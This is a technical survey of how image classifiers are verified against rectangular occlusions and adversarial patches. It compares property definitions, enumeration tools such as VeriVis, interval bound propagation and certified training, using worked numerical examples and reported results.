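# Verifying image classifiers against rectangular occlusions of a given size

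## The property: one label for every position of the rectangle

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one label from a fixed list, such as the digits 0 to 9 or types of traffic sign. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which learn to assign labels from labelled examples. Occlusion replaces the pixels inside a rectangle of the image with other values, roughly as a strip of tape hides part of a road sign. This can change the label. In *OccRob*, Guo, Zhou and colleagues (2023) show a 70 km/h sign that a network labels as 30 km/h after a 5×5 block of pixels is changed, and another sign that gets the same wrong label when a 3×3 block is replaced with a single colour.

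An accuracy score on ordinary photographs does not reveal this, and trying the rectangle in a handful of places can miss the one where it changes the label. Verification aims to show that, for a given network, image and rectangle size, the label stays the same wherever the rectangle goes. Researchers have proved or refuted such statements by brute-force testing, by bounding the network's scores, with logical solvers and by other means. Their results need careful comparison because studies differ in which positions they consider and even in how they define the rectangle.

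### Scores, labels and the occluded image

A greyscale image of width W and height H is a grid of W × H numbers, usually scaled to run from 0 for black to 1 for white. (Colour images have three numbers per pixel, but what follows is nearly the same for them.) *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines a classifier as a function from such grids to a list of scores, one per class. The label of an image is the class with the highest score. A neural network computes the scores through layers of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant, the bias, and in many networks applies ReLU, the function max(0, z). A forward pass is one run of the network on one image.

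The margin is the score of the predicted class minus the highest score of any other class. If a network gives an image 7.1 for "3", 5.0 for "8" and less for every other digit, the margin is 2.1. After an occlusion, the label is still "3" as long as the score for "3" exceeds all the others. Most verification methods therefore check whether the predicted class's score minus each other class's score stays above zero.

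Now write w and h for the width and height of the rectangle, and (a, b) for its placement, meaning the column and row of its top-left corner. The rectangle covers columns a to a + w − 1 and rows b to b + h − 1. In a uniform occlusion all covered pixels take one colour c. The occluded image x′ then follows a rule with two cases, which Goyal and Dutta (2026), in *Some Complexity Results for Robustness Verification of Binarized Neural Networks*, write out in equivalent form:

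x′(i, j) = c, if pixel (i, j) lies inside the rectangle;

x′(i, j) = x(i, j), if it lies outside.

The property itself takes one line:

for every allowed placement (a, b), label(x′) = label(x).

Guo and colleagues call it local occlusion robustness, "local" because it concerns one given image.

If a w×h rectangle moves in whole pixels and stays inside a W×H image, its left edge can sit in any column from 1 to W − w + 1 and its top edge in any row from 1 to H − h + 1, which gives (W − w + 1)(H − h + 1) placements. A 5×5 rectangle has 24 × 24 = 576 placements on a 28×28 image, the size of the MNIST handwritten digits used in much of this research. Larger rectangles have fewer, and a 20×20 one has only 81. The count never exceeds the number of pixels, so if the rectangle has one fixed colour, a few hundred forward passes are enough to check the property for a digit. *Towards Practical Verification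 of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) derives the same formula for the tool VeriVis, which tests every position one by one.

If the rectangle can also be any of 256 grey levels, the 576 placements give 147,456 uniformly occluded images, which a computer can still check one by one. If each of the 25 covered pixels can take its own grey level, a single placement has 256²⁵ possible fillings, about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, which is too many to check individually.

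### What has to be fixed before the statement has one meaning

"Every allowed placement" can refer to different sets of positions. Pei and colleagues use whole-pixel positions. Guo and colleagues also allow positions between pixels, where the rectangle covers some pixels only partly and each of those pixels takes a blend of its old value and the fill value. There are infinitely many such positions, so testing images one by one cannot cover them all. Real-valued positions include the whole-pixel ones, so a proof for the former also holds for the latter. The reverse is not true, because a network may give the correct label with the rectangle at columns 7 and 8 but a different label at 7.4.

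Definitions differ on whether the rectangle may extend past the edge of the image. In VeriVis it stays inside, and Goyal and Dutta also require this. Guo and colleagues let its top-left corner be anywhere in the image, so the rectangle may extend past the right and lower edges. On the 28×28 digit, counting whole pixels only, this raises the number of placements for a 5×5 rectangle from 576 to 784. The additional 208 act as smaller rectangles. For example, with its corner in the bottom-right pixel, the 5×5 rectangle covers only that pixel. A network can pass all 576 placements and fail on one of the 208, so the two definitions can give different verdicts on the same network and image.

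Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, use a coarser property. They divide the image into non-overlapping groups of pixels and let an attacker alter up to k groups. If the groups are 4×4 tiles, a 28×28 image has 49 of them, whereas a 4×4 rectangle has 625 possible positions. With k = 1, a proof over the tiles omits every rectangle that straddles two of them. With k = 4, the altered area can contain any such rectangle, but the attacker can also alter four tiles scattered across the image, so the property is harder to satisfy. Their method also limits the total size of the change within each group.

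The pixel values allowed inside the rectangle matter even more. The narrowest version of the property fixes a single colour, usually black, while a wider one requires the label to stay the same for every uniform colour. In a non-uniform occlusion, each covered pixel may take its own value within a stated range, but papers define that range differently. Guo and colleagues, who call this "multiform" occlusion, centre the range on the original pixel value, so with a threshold of 0.1, a value of 0.8 may become anything from 0.7 to 0.9. Goyal and Dutta give the range of the new value as −ε to ε in one place and as 0 to 255 in the formal problem. If the range is −ε to ε, a bright pixel may be unable to keep its original value, and whether pixels can keep their values determines whether proofs carry over between rectangle sizes. The widest version allows an adversarial patch, a rectangle whose contents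 an attacker chooses freely. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (Das, Ugare and colleagues, 2026) defines the patch threat as arbitrary changes within any w × h region of the image, with one subproblem per location.

A proof that lets the pixels in the rectangle take any values also covers every uniform colour at the same placements, but a proof that allows only small changes to the original values does not. Guo and colleagues describe uniform occlusion as a special case of multiform occlusion. This is true only if the threshold on how much each pixel can change is large enough for the pixels to reach the uniform colour. For example, a white pixel cannot turn black with a threshold of 0.4.

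The label on the right-hand side of the property can be the network's own label for the clean image or the true label. Pei and colleagues use the network's own label. A classifier that answers "7" to everything is then robust to any occlusion, and an image that the network mislabels can pass if the wrong label stays the same under occlusion. Nakagawa and colleagues require the label under attack, the original label and the true label all to agree, so the network must also classify the clean image correctly. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness, uses this stricter version. Goyal and Dutta refer to the "correct label" in their theorem on uniform occlusion, but their algorithm gets that label by running the network on the unoccluded image, so it checks only that the network's label doesn't change.

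Finally, the statement may concern one image or all of them, a distinction Pei and colleagues make with the terms "locally safe" and "globally safe". No useful classifier can satisfy the global version in its plain form. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen observe that some images always lie close to the boundary between two classes, where a small change flips the label. For occlusion by a fixed colour, there is a shorter argument. If the label never changed, for any image and any placement, we could cover an image with black rectangles one after another until it was entirely black, and its label would stay the same because the property would also apply to each partly covered image. For a 28×28 image, 36 placements of a 5×5 rectangle are enough. Every image would therefore share its label with the black image, and the classifier would be constant. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen respond by requiring stability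 only for images above a certain confidence level. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) contains a still weaker condition, under which two labels must agree only when the network is confident in both.

### Verifiers, proofs and counterexamples

A verifier is a program that tries to prove a property of a network or to find a violation. In *Formal Reasoning About Confidence and Automated Verification of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Akshay and colleagues (2025) write this task as a triple ⟨N, P, Q⟩, where N is a network, P is a condition on the inputs and Q is a condition on the outputs. The property holds if every input that satisfies P leads to an output that satisfies Q. A counterexample is an input that satisfies P but leads to an output that violates Q. For occlusion, a counterexample is an occluded image that the network labels differently from the original.

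Afzal and colleagues also supply a small grammar for building such properties, but it generates only the output condition Q. "Same label as before" is one of the conditions it can express. For P they keep the usual choice in the field, all images within a small distance of the original. Local occlusion robustness fits the triple, but its P has to describe the occluded images, which the grammar can't do. The grammar does offer some useful alternatives for Q. A "relaxed" condition excludes counterexamples in which the network has low confidence in its new label. A "strong" condition is violated if confidence collapses, even when the label stays the same, as when the confidence for an image of a ship fell from 96% to 22% under a slight perturbation. Another condition requires only that the set of the k highest-scoring classes stay the same. These conditions don't depend on how the image changed,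 so they make sense for rectangles too.

A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns a proof or a violation. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Serious incomplete verifiers overestimate the set of possible outputs. As Das and colleagues describe the technique, the verifier encloses all permitted inputs in a simple shape, such as a box with an interval for each pixel, and pushes that shape through the network layer by layer, widening it wherever the exact result would be too complicated to store. If the widened set of outputs contains only one label, the property holds. If it contains two, the second may come from the widening, so the result is inconclusive. Nakagawa and colleagues therefore warn that an incomplete verifier may fail to prove that a robust network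 is robust.

Complete verifiers avoid that ambiguity but take more time. Guo and colleagues describe methods based on logical solvers as sound and complete, but completeness depends on having enough time, and some of their queries reached the 60-second limit without an answer. For one fixed colour and whole-pixel placements, testing all 576 images is also sound and complete, up to the precision of the computer's arithmetic.

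The yearly competition for neural-network verifiers awards 10 points for a correct proof or a correct counterexample, gives none for a time-out or an "unknown", and deducts 150 for a wrong answer (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). When two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has the burden of proof. This is sensible because anyone can check a counterexample with one forward pass, whereas a proof covers more inputs than anyone could run.

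The competition's file format can express an occlusion property because it permits an "or" over several boxes of inputs. One placement of a non-uniform occlusion is such a box, with an interval for each covered pixel and a single value for each of the others. The 5×5 property on a digit becomes 576 boxes joined by "or". A box can't exactly represent a uniform occlusion of unknown colour, because the covered pixels have to change together and a box lets them vary separately. A verifier that uses the box anyway stays sound, but it may report a violation that no single colour can produce.

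Rounding also complicates verification, because many verifiers assume exact real arithmetic while a deployed network rounds its numbers. Until 2026 the organisers accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints within a small tolerance, so in principle one tool's proof and another's counterexample could both count as correct. Now the input must satisfy its constraints exactly, and the organisers recompute the output in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output misses by at most 0.0001 still earns its points but no longer counts against a tool that reported a proof. If an occluded image's margin is that close to zero, its label can depend on the software that runs the network. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that no rule of this kind removes the problem.

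### What does not follow from a proof

When the occluding colour is fixed, a proof for a 5×5 rectangle does not also prove the property for smaller rectangles. A three-pixel example shows this. The image is a single row with pixel values (1, 1, 1), and the occluding colour is 0. The classifier multiplies the pixels by the weights (−2, 3, −2), adds the products and then adds a bias of 2.5. The label is "positive" if the score is above 0 and "negative" otherwise.

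| Covered pixels | Occluded image | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | (1, 1, 1) | 1.5 | positive |
| first and second | (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | positive |
| second and third | (1, 0, 0) | 0.5 | positive |
| first only | (0, 1, 1) | 3.5 | positive |
| second only | (1, 0, 1) | −1.5 | negative |
| third only | (1, 1, 0) | 3.5 | positive |

The label stays the same for both placements of a two-pixel rectangle, but it changes for the middle of the three placements of a one-pixel rectangle. The middle pixel raises the score and its neighbours lower it. A two-pixel rectangle that removes the middle pixel also removes a neighbour, which makes up for part of the loss, while a one-pixel rectangle can remove the middle pixel alone. Letting the two-pixel rectangle extend past the right edge doesn't change the result, because the extra placement covers only the third pixel and gives a score of 3.5.

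The inference also fails if the rectangle can take any uniform colour. If both covered pixels take some colour c between 0 and 1, the score is 0.5 + c at either placement, so the two-pixel property holds for every such c. The one-pixel property still fails at c = 0.

Conversely, a classifier can keep its label for every position of a small rectangle but change it for a larger one. With weights (1, 1, 1) and a bias of −1.5, the same image scores 1.5. Covering any one pixel with 0 lowers the score to 0.5, and covering two lowers it to −0.5, which changes the label.

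A proof for larger rectangles does cover smaller ones when each covered pixel may independently keep its original value. Suppose a verifier has proved the property for 5×5 rectangles under that condition. Any 2×2 rectangle lies inside some 5×5 placement, though near an edge the larger rectangle may have to be shifted inwards. If the four shared pixels take their values from the small occlusion and the other 21 keep their original values, the result is both the small occlusion and a permitted 5×5 occlusion, so the proof already covers it. The argument requires that both sizes allow the same range of values and that this range include each pixel's original value. It also requires every smaller placement to lie inside a larger one, which may not be true of rectangles confined to fixed tiles. In the three-pixel case, a two-pixel rectangle with free contents could keep the first pixel at 1 and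 set the second to 0. The score would be −1.5, so the two-pixel property would fail along with the one-pixel property.

Guo and colleagues' measurements fit this. Their multiform range is centred on the original value, so every 2×2 counterexample is also a 5×5 counterexample. They tested six networks at five thresholds each, and the larger rectangle produced more non-robust images in 29 of the 30 comparisons and the same number in the other. For one mid-sized digit network at a threshold of 0.40, the count rose from 6 of 30 images to 22. If they had filled the rectangles with solid black, the counts would not necessarily have risen.

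A proof for one colour of rectangle likewise doesn't cover other colours. In the first three-pixel example, a one-pixel rectangle with the colour 0.6 doesn't change the label at any position, since even over the middle pixel the score is 0.3. With the colour 0, it flips the label. For a network with ReLU neurons, testing only the two extreme colours isn't enough, because the label can change between them. For example, if an image has one pixel of colour c and the score is ReLU(c − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − c) − 0.25, black and white both give 0.25, but mid-grey gives −0.25. A nominally black sticker will rarely produce the exact pixel value 0 in a photograph, so a proof for that value alone is of little use against real stickers.

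A fixed-colour proof does not extend to other shapes either. A 3×8 rectangle and a 4×6 rectangle cover the same number of pixels, but neither contains the other. Even a 3×8 rectangle turned on its side needs a separate check, as do circles, slanted strips and pairs of rectangles. Free contents help with shape as they do with size. If each covered pixel may take any permitted value, including its original one, the proof covers any shape that fits inside the rectangle, with any permitted filling.

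Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen point out that robustness around a set of inputs does not imply robustness around an unseen one. Even a new photograph of the same road sign is an unseen input, because its pixel values differ. If a verifier proves the property for 80 of 100 test images, 80% is a reasonable estimate of how often the property holds for similar images, but the result does not prove that it holds for any particular new image.

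## VeriVis: testing every position one by one

If a rectangle has a fixed size and colour and moves in whole pixels, each image has only finitely many occluded versions, so a program can check the property by running the network on all of them. No step overestimates, so the answer is never "unknown". A program that needs only a verdict can stop at the first counterexample, so refuting the property takes less computation than proving it.

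The check uses only the classifier's labels, so it works on a network of any size and design, including a commercial service whose owner keeps the network secret. When Pei and colleagues published VeriVis in 2017, they noted that Reluplex, a solver-based verifier, had only handled networks with five inputs and about three hundred neurons. However, VeriVis's proof holds only for the exact classifier that produced the labels, and the owner of an online service can replace the network at any time. The proof also assumes that the classifier always gives the same image the same label.

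The rectangle doesn't have to be a single colour. Pei and colleagues define occlusion with a "predefined mask image", so the rectangle could contain a logo or a photograph of a particular sticker. The number of cases to enumerate depends on how many fillings are possible, so one fixed pattern requires as many checks as one fixed colour. Goyal and Dutta credit the uniform colour with greatly shrinking the set of possible changes, which is true compared with letting every pixel vary.

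### Critical parameter values

VeriVis covers twelve kinds of image change, including occlusion, rotation, blurring and changes of brightness. Some have a continuous parameter, such as a rotation angle, which can take infinitely many values between −2 and 2 degrees. Pei and colleagues can still cover the whole range because digital images are discrete. Pixel coordinates and pixel values are whole numbers, so after rounding, many slightly different angles produce the same image. VeriVis needs to test only one angle from each such group.

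The tested values are called critical parameter values. For an image I and a transformation T, they form a finite increasing sequence c₁ < c₂ < … < cₘ. For every value c between two neighbours cᵢ and cᵢ₊₁, the image T(I; c) is identical to T(I; cᵢ) or T(I; cᵢ₊₁). To find the sequence, VeriVis lists, for each pixel, the coordinates to which the transformation could move it and the values it could take. For each outcome, it computes a parameter value that produces it and keeps that value if it lies in the permitted range. For rotations from −2 to 2 degrees, a 224×224 image needs at most 95,496 angles.

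Occlusion needs no such calculation, because the critical values are all the whole-pixel placements at which the mask fits inside the image. Pei and colleagues therefore give the complexity as O(n), meaning that it grows at most in proportion to the number of pixels n. The complexity is O(n²) for rotation and O(n³) for shear, which slants the image. The list of occluded images doesn't depend on the classifier, so VeriVis can prepare it once and reuse it for other networks.

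These figures count forward passes, but each pass also takes longer on a larger image, so the running time grows faster than n. In a convolutional network, which slides the same small filters across the whole picture, the work per pass is roughly proportional to n. Doubling an image's width and height then means about four times as many passes, each taking about four times as long.

### The occlusion results from 2017

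Pei and colleagues tested occlusion on six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They used ten images per network and counted the placements that changed the top label. The last column shows their averages divided by the number of placements.

| Network | Input size | Placements | Average violations per image | Share of placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 224×224 | 33,856 | 4,635.4 | 13.7% |
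| VGG-19 | 224×224 | 33,856 | 1,657.2 | 4.9% |
| MobileNet | 224×224 | 33,856 | 3,960.5 | 11.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 224×224 | 33,856 | 1,699 | 5.0% |
| Xception | 299×299 | 67,081 | 5,253.5 | 7.8% |
| Inception-v3 | 299×299 | 67,081 | 1,805 | 2.7% |

In one of these violations, VGG-19 changed its label for a picture from "park bench" to "peacock".

The averages don't show how many of the ten images were robust. VGG-19 averaged 1,657.2 violations per image, or 16,572 in total, which is fewer than the 33,856 placements on a single image. These violations could all have come from one image or been spread across all ten. VGG-16 had 46,354 violations in total, so at least two images failed. Ten images are also too few to rank the networks.

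Pei and colleagues report that VeriVis verified 31.7% of test images on average across four transformations, none of which was occlusion. The average comes from tests of MobileNet on 100,000 images: 28.5% for median smoothing, 34.6% for erosion, 31% for dilation and 32.8% for reflection. Each of these transformations has at most four critical values. At the speed measured for VGG-19, checking 100,000 images for occlusion would have taken about nine months. Two other prominent results also come from transformations other than occlusion. VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many violations as a gradient-based search for brightness changes, and the retraining that cut violations by up to 60.2% dealt with smoothing, brightness and translation.

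The paper doesn't give the size of the mask, but it can be inferred from the number of placements, which is 33,856 (184²) for the smaller images and 67,081 (259²) for the larger ones. By the paper's formula, a square mask of width w has 224 − w + 1 positions along each side of the smaller image, so w = 41. The larger image gives the same width. Such a mask covers 3.4% of a 224×224 image and 1.9% of a 299×299 one. A 40×40 mask would be a more natural choice, and it fits the counts if the "+ 1" was left out by mistake. The smaller image would then have 185² = 34,225 placements. If the mistake was only in the table, it didn't affect the verification. If the program also left out the last row and column of positions, it missed 369 placements, and an image in which it found no violations would not have been fully verified.

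The experiment also included four networks that steer a car from camera images. For these, a violation is a change in steering angle above a set threshold. The placement counts imply a 21×21 mask, or a 20×20 mask if they contain the same error. The average number of violations ranged from 65.4 in 40,592 placements, for a network called Rambo, to 2,530.5 in 6,400, for one modelled on Nvidia's Dave-2 system. In one case, the mask changed the Dave-2-based network's steering angle from 4 degrees right to 44 degrees right.

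Checking every placement on VGG-19 took 238.4 seconds per image on a laptop with a GTX 1070 graphics card. The laptop processed the occluded versions of each image in batches, which took 5.9 milliseconds per version instead of 103.9. Running the 33,856 passes one at a time would have taken almost an hour.

Pei and colleagues also tried occlusion on image-recognition services from Google, Clarifai, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon, and found between 75.6 and 187.8 violations per image on average. At the price they quote, $0.001 per query, testing all 33,856 placements costs about $34 per image. Sending the queries one at a time takes about eight and a half hours at Google's response time of 0.9 seconds.

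### Semantify-NN: the size of the patch as a parameter

*Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) presents Semantify-NN, a method for verifying networks against changes such as hue shifts and rotations. It expresses the change as extra layers in front of the network, so that an ordinary verifier can bound the result. Mohapatra and colleagues don't use these layers for occlusion. They describe a square patch with three whole numbers, the two coordinates of its top-left corner and its side length, and run the network on every combination.

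Guo and colleagues describe this check as restricted to uniform occlusions at whole-pixel positions. They are right about the positions, but a fixed pattern would work just as well as a uniform colour. The occlusion's contents must be fixed because they are not among the three parameters.

Because the patch size is a parameter, the method can also find how large the patch can become before the label changes. The paper defines this limit generally as the largest bound up to which no permitted change alters the label. A fixed-colour proof for one size doesn't cover smaller sizes, so the program has to check every size from one pixel upwards. On a 28×28 digit, checking twelve sizes at 784 positions each takes 9,408 forward passes.

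The average side length was between 10.6 and 11.6 pixels for four networks that classify digits. It was about 3.3 for three networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32 colour photographs, and 2.7 for a network that classifies German traffic signs. An 11×11 patch covers 15% of a digit image, while a 3×3 patch covers less than 1% of a CIFAR-10 picture. Average run times ranged from 0.14 to 1.28 seconds. OccRob, the solver-based tool of Guo and colleagues, took 29 to 51 seconds on average for uniform occlusions on its smallest digit network, though it also covers positions between pixels.

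Mohapatra and colleagues argue that enumeration cannot handle continuous parameters, because a classifier that passes at 30° and at 30.00009° could still be fooled by some angle in between. VeriVis can enumerate rotations because it moves each pixel to the nearest whole coordinate, so the image changes in jumps. Their own method, Semantify-NN, blends neighbouring pixels and keeps the real-valued result, so the image can change continuously with the angle. With the same blending, the image can also change continuously as a rectangle moves between pixels. Enumeration can cover these placements only if the software rounds each blended value to one of 256 levels, and the list is then much longer than the list of whole-pixel placements.

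### What each extra freedom costs

When two parameters vary together, VeriVis tests every pair of values, so the number of tests is the product of the numbers of values for each parameter. Checking each parameter separately can't replace this, because Pei and colleagues found more violations for combinations of smoothing, brightness and translation than the product of the separate counts.

The table below applies the same arithmetic to occlusion. The rectangle is 5×5 on the digit and 41×41 on the photograph, except in the two rows where its size varies. The times assume 7 milliseconds per pass, the rate implied by the VGG-19 run.

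| What may vary | Cases, 28×28 digit | Cases, 224×224 photograph | Time on VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| position | 576 | 33,856 | 4 minutes |
| position and side length of a square | 7,714 | 3,771,600 | 7 hours |
| position and 256 grey levels | 147,456 | 8,667,136 | 17 hours |
| positions of two identical rectangles | 166,176 | 573 million | 47 days |
| position, width and height | 164,836 | 635 million | 52 days |
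| position and every uniform colour | – | 5.7 × 10¹¹ | 127 years |

Swapping two identical rectangles changes nothing, so N placements give N(N + 1)/2 cases. Counting every width and height, there are W(W + 1)/2 × H(H + 1)/2 rectangles, or about n²/4 for a square image. The last row is so large because a colour pixel has three values, which give 256³, or about 16.8 million, colours.

Faster hardware would help with most of the checks in this table. A machine a thousand times as fast as the 2017 laptop would finish the two-rectangle check in about an hour and the last row in about 46 days. It would still be far too slow to check two rectangles that can each take any uniform colour, which give more than 10²³ cases.

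### Searches that skip positions

Researchers often reduce computation by testing only some of the cases. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025), for example, tests black and white rectangles on traffic signs, one or two at a time, against LISA-CNN, a small sign-reading network. The widths and heights run from 5% to 50% of the sign in steps of 5 percentage points, which makes 100 sizes. The search for a sticker that works at the same location on all the signs almost always succeeded. Each sticker found is a genuine counterexample, but a failed search would have left all the sizes between the steps untested. Results for neighbouring values are a poor guide to those in between. When Pei and colleagues plotted which brightness changes caused violations, they found no obvious pattern.

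*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi, 2025) presents a much larger sweep, PatchMap. Kimhi and colleagues pasted ready-made adversarial patches onto ImageNet photographs and recorded the output of a ResNet-50, an architecture that Pei and colleagues had tested in 2017. The contents of each patch are fixed, so testing every position could have settled whether the property holds. But they moved the patches two pixels at a time in both directions, which covers only about one position in four, although they call the benchmark "spatially exhaustive".

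The sweep also seems to cover fewer than the 50,000 images in its design. Testing ten patches at three sizes on each image would produce 1.5 million maps of 12,544 positions each, or about 19 billion forward passes. Kimhi and colleagues report 110 million passes, enough for fewer than 9,000 complete maps. Excluding patches that would cross the edge of the image explains only a small part of the difference.

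Even so, the failures it found are real, and they show how much position matters. A 50×50 patch designed to make networks classify images as plates fooled ResNet-50 at some location in 84% of the images that the network had classified correctly, but at a random location in only 39%. Kimhi and colleagues also used a second network to find the main object and placed the patch there, which raised the rate only to 46%. When the same patch was shrunk to 25×25, it fooled the network at some location in 79% of the images, at a random location in 19% and at the guided location in 21%. A test that tries one plausible position per image would therefore miss most of the vulnerable images at the smaller size.

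The rectangular occlusion attack in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification* (Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik, 2019) varies the rectangle's contents as well as its position, looking for the most harmful combination. Optimising the contents separately at every position would be slow, so the attack has two steps. It first slides a mid-grey rectangle over the image and keeps the position with the highest loss, a measure of how far the network's output is from the correct answer. It then fills the rectangle at that position with noise, using projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the loss while keeping them within the allowed range.

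The grey rectangle moves 5 pixels at a time on 224×224 photographs of faces and 2 pixels at a time on 32×32 traffic signs. This tests 961 of the 24,025 positions where a 70×70 rectangle fits inside a face photograph, and 169 of the 676 where a 7×7 rectangle fits inside a sign image. A faster version ranks the positions by how sensitive the loss is to the pixels under the rectangle, then runs the network on only the top 30 for faces or the top 10 for signs.

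An attack that changes the label has produced a counterexample, but the network may still not be robust if the attack fails. The search may have skipped the harmful position, and the worst position for a grey rectangle may not be the worst for noise. Gradient descent may also stop before it reaches the most harmful noise.

Wu and colleagues designed the attack for training networks. They tested a sign classifier on 40 stop signs with simulated adversarial stickers. Training on attacked images raised its accuracy on these signs from 25% to 90.5%, while its accuracy on unaltered traffic signs of all kinds fell from 98.7% to 92.5%. For face recognition with a patch over 10% of the image, accuracy rose from 41% to 98%. These gains were measured against particular attacks, and a stronger attack could reduce them. Wu and colleagues left open whether anyone could develop effective methods to certify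 robustness against such rectangles.

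## Interval bounds: rectangles whose contents may vary

Enumeration fails once each pixel under the rectangle can take its own grey level, because a single 5×5 placement then has about 10⁶⁰ fillings. Trying only black and white for each pixel still leaves 2²⁵, or about 34 million, fillings per placement and 19 billion for a whole digit, and would prove nothing about the greys in between. The verifier therefore has to cover all the fillings of a rectangle at once. The simplest method, interval bound propagation (IBP), records a lowest and a highest value for each pixel and works out how low and how high each neuron can then go.

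### Pushing a box through the network

For one placement of the rectangle, the box lets each covered pixel range from 0 to 1 and fixes every other pixel at its original value. If the rectangle may change pixels only slightly, as in the multiform occlusions of Guo and colleagues, each covered pixel has a narrower interval around its original value.

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, describe each interval by its centre m and its radius r, which is half its width. A linear layer with weights W and biases b then turns the old centres and radii into new ones:

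new centres = W m + b

new radii = |W| r

Here |W| is the matrix of the weights' absolute values. Each input can change a neuron's value by at most the input's radius times the absolute value of its weight, and in the worst case all these changes have the same sign. Convolutional layers are linear too, so the same rule applies. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the verifier applies it to both ends of the interval, and [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

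At the last layer, every class has a lower and an upper bound on its score. If the correct class's lower bound is above every other class's upper bound, no filling can change the label. A slightly better test treats the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival's, as a neuron of its own and checks that its lower bound is positive for every rival.

For the three-pixel classifier with weights (−2, 3, −2) and bias 2.5, let the first two pixels of the image (1, 1, 1) take any values from 0 to 1. The pixel intervals have centres (0.5, 0.5, 1) and radii (0.5, 0.5, 0). The score has centre −1 + 1.5 − 2 + 2.5 = 1 and radius 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, so it lies between −1.5 and 3.5. These bounds don't prove that the score stays positive, and no method could, because filling the two pixels with (1, 0) gives a score of −1.5.

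The bounds are exact for a single linear layer but may not be for two. Suppose two covered pixels have values p and q between 0 and 1. One neuron computes p + q, another computes p − q, and the score is the first minus the second plus 0.5. The score equals 2q + 0.5, so it never falls below 0.5. IBP puts the first neuron between 0 and 2, the second between −1 and 1, and the score between −0.5 and 3.5. To reach −0.5, p would have to be 0 for the first neuron and 1 for the second. IBP allows this because it treats the two neurons' intervals as independent, even though both neurons read the same pixels.

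Mao and colleagues measure this loss as "tightness", the exact radius divided by the IBP radius, which is 0.5 in the example. For purely linear networks, they prove that the exact radius comes from multiplying the weight matrices and then taking the absolute value of each entry. IBP takes absolute values before multiplying, so opposite effects can't cancel. In networks with random initial weights, tightness falls polynomially with width and exponentially with depth. In their small ReLU example, the rival class always scores at least 0.3 below the correct one, but the IBP bounds allow it to score up to 0.6 above.

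### Why each placement needs its own box

A 5×5 rectangle on a digit needs 576 boxes, one for each placement. Replacing them with a single box that covers every placement can make the bounds too loose to certify anything. For a black rectangle, each pixel in the single box ranges from black to its original value. On the three-pixel image, this gives scores from −1.5 to 5.5, although both placements of a two-pixel black rectangle score 0.5. The lowest score comes from (1, 0, 1), an image that no two-pixel rectangle can produce because only the middle pixel is black. With a separate box for each placement of the black rectangle, all the radii are zero, so IBP becomes an ordinary forward pass and returns exactly 0.5.

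The single box also contains the fully covered, all-black image, so even a more precise verifier could certify an image only if the classifier gives it the same label as the all-black one. For digits, this rules out at least nine of the ten classes. If the rectangle's contents can take any values, the box contains every possible image, and only a constant classifier could be certified.

Mziou-Sallami and Adjed (2022), in *Towards a Certification of Deep Image Classifiers against Convolutional Attacks*, build a box of this kind for filters such as blurring. They compute a lower and an upper image from the smallest and largest values in each pixel's neighbourhood, then pass both to DeepPoly, a verifier with tighter bounds than plain intervals. They list occlusion as a type of attack but derive no bounds for it. Applying the same method to every placement of a black rectangle would give an entirely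 black lower image and the original as the upper image, which is the box that fails.

Grouping a few neighbouring placements is less wasteful. Four placements of a 5×5 rectangle, one pixel apart in each direction, together cover a 6×6 area, so if the contents may vary freely, their common box is that of a 6×6 rectangle. A digit then needs 144 boxes instead of 576, but the network has to be robust to a larger rectangle. The verifier can also reuse proofs. If the intervals for a new placement at some layer fit within intervals already shown to be safe, the verifier can skip the remaining layers. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) reports speed-ups of up to two to three times from this method.

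When the rectangle has one unknown colour, using several boxes can work better than using one. A single box from 0 to 1 lets the covered pixels vary separately, which gives the spurious −1.5 again on the three-pixel image. The verifier can instead divide the colours into five ranges of width 0.2 and use a box for each. For colours from 0 to 0.2, the score has centre 0.6 and radius 0.5, so it stays above zero, and it stays further above zero for the lighter ranges. Five boxes per placement therefore prove the property for every colour, including those between the 256 grey levels. A real network may need much narrower ranges. Guo and colleagues split the range of positions for a similar reason.

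### Training a network so that the intervals stay narrow

In *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (2020), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used one box per placement to build the first certified defence against adversarial patches. They had found that two earlier defences, which try to remove the patch before classification, failed against an attacker who knew about them. One of these defences smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. With 42×42 patches in the corners of ImageNet photographs, its accuracy fell from 78% under a standard attack to 14% under one that accounted for the smoothing.

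The verifier runs IBP at every position and keeps the lowest margin for each rival class. On a 32×32 CIFAR-10 image, this takes 961 runs for a 2×2 patch and 784 for a 5×5 patch. Each run takes little more computation than one or two forward passes, so checking every position is practical. However, IBP would prove little about an ordinary network.

Chiang and colleagues therefore train the network on the bounds. They adjust the weights to raise the worst-case margins, rather than the correct class's score relative to the others as in standard training. This rewards networks whose intervals stay narrow. The intervals start at zero width and grow during training, which is otherwise unstable.

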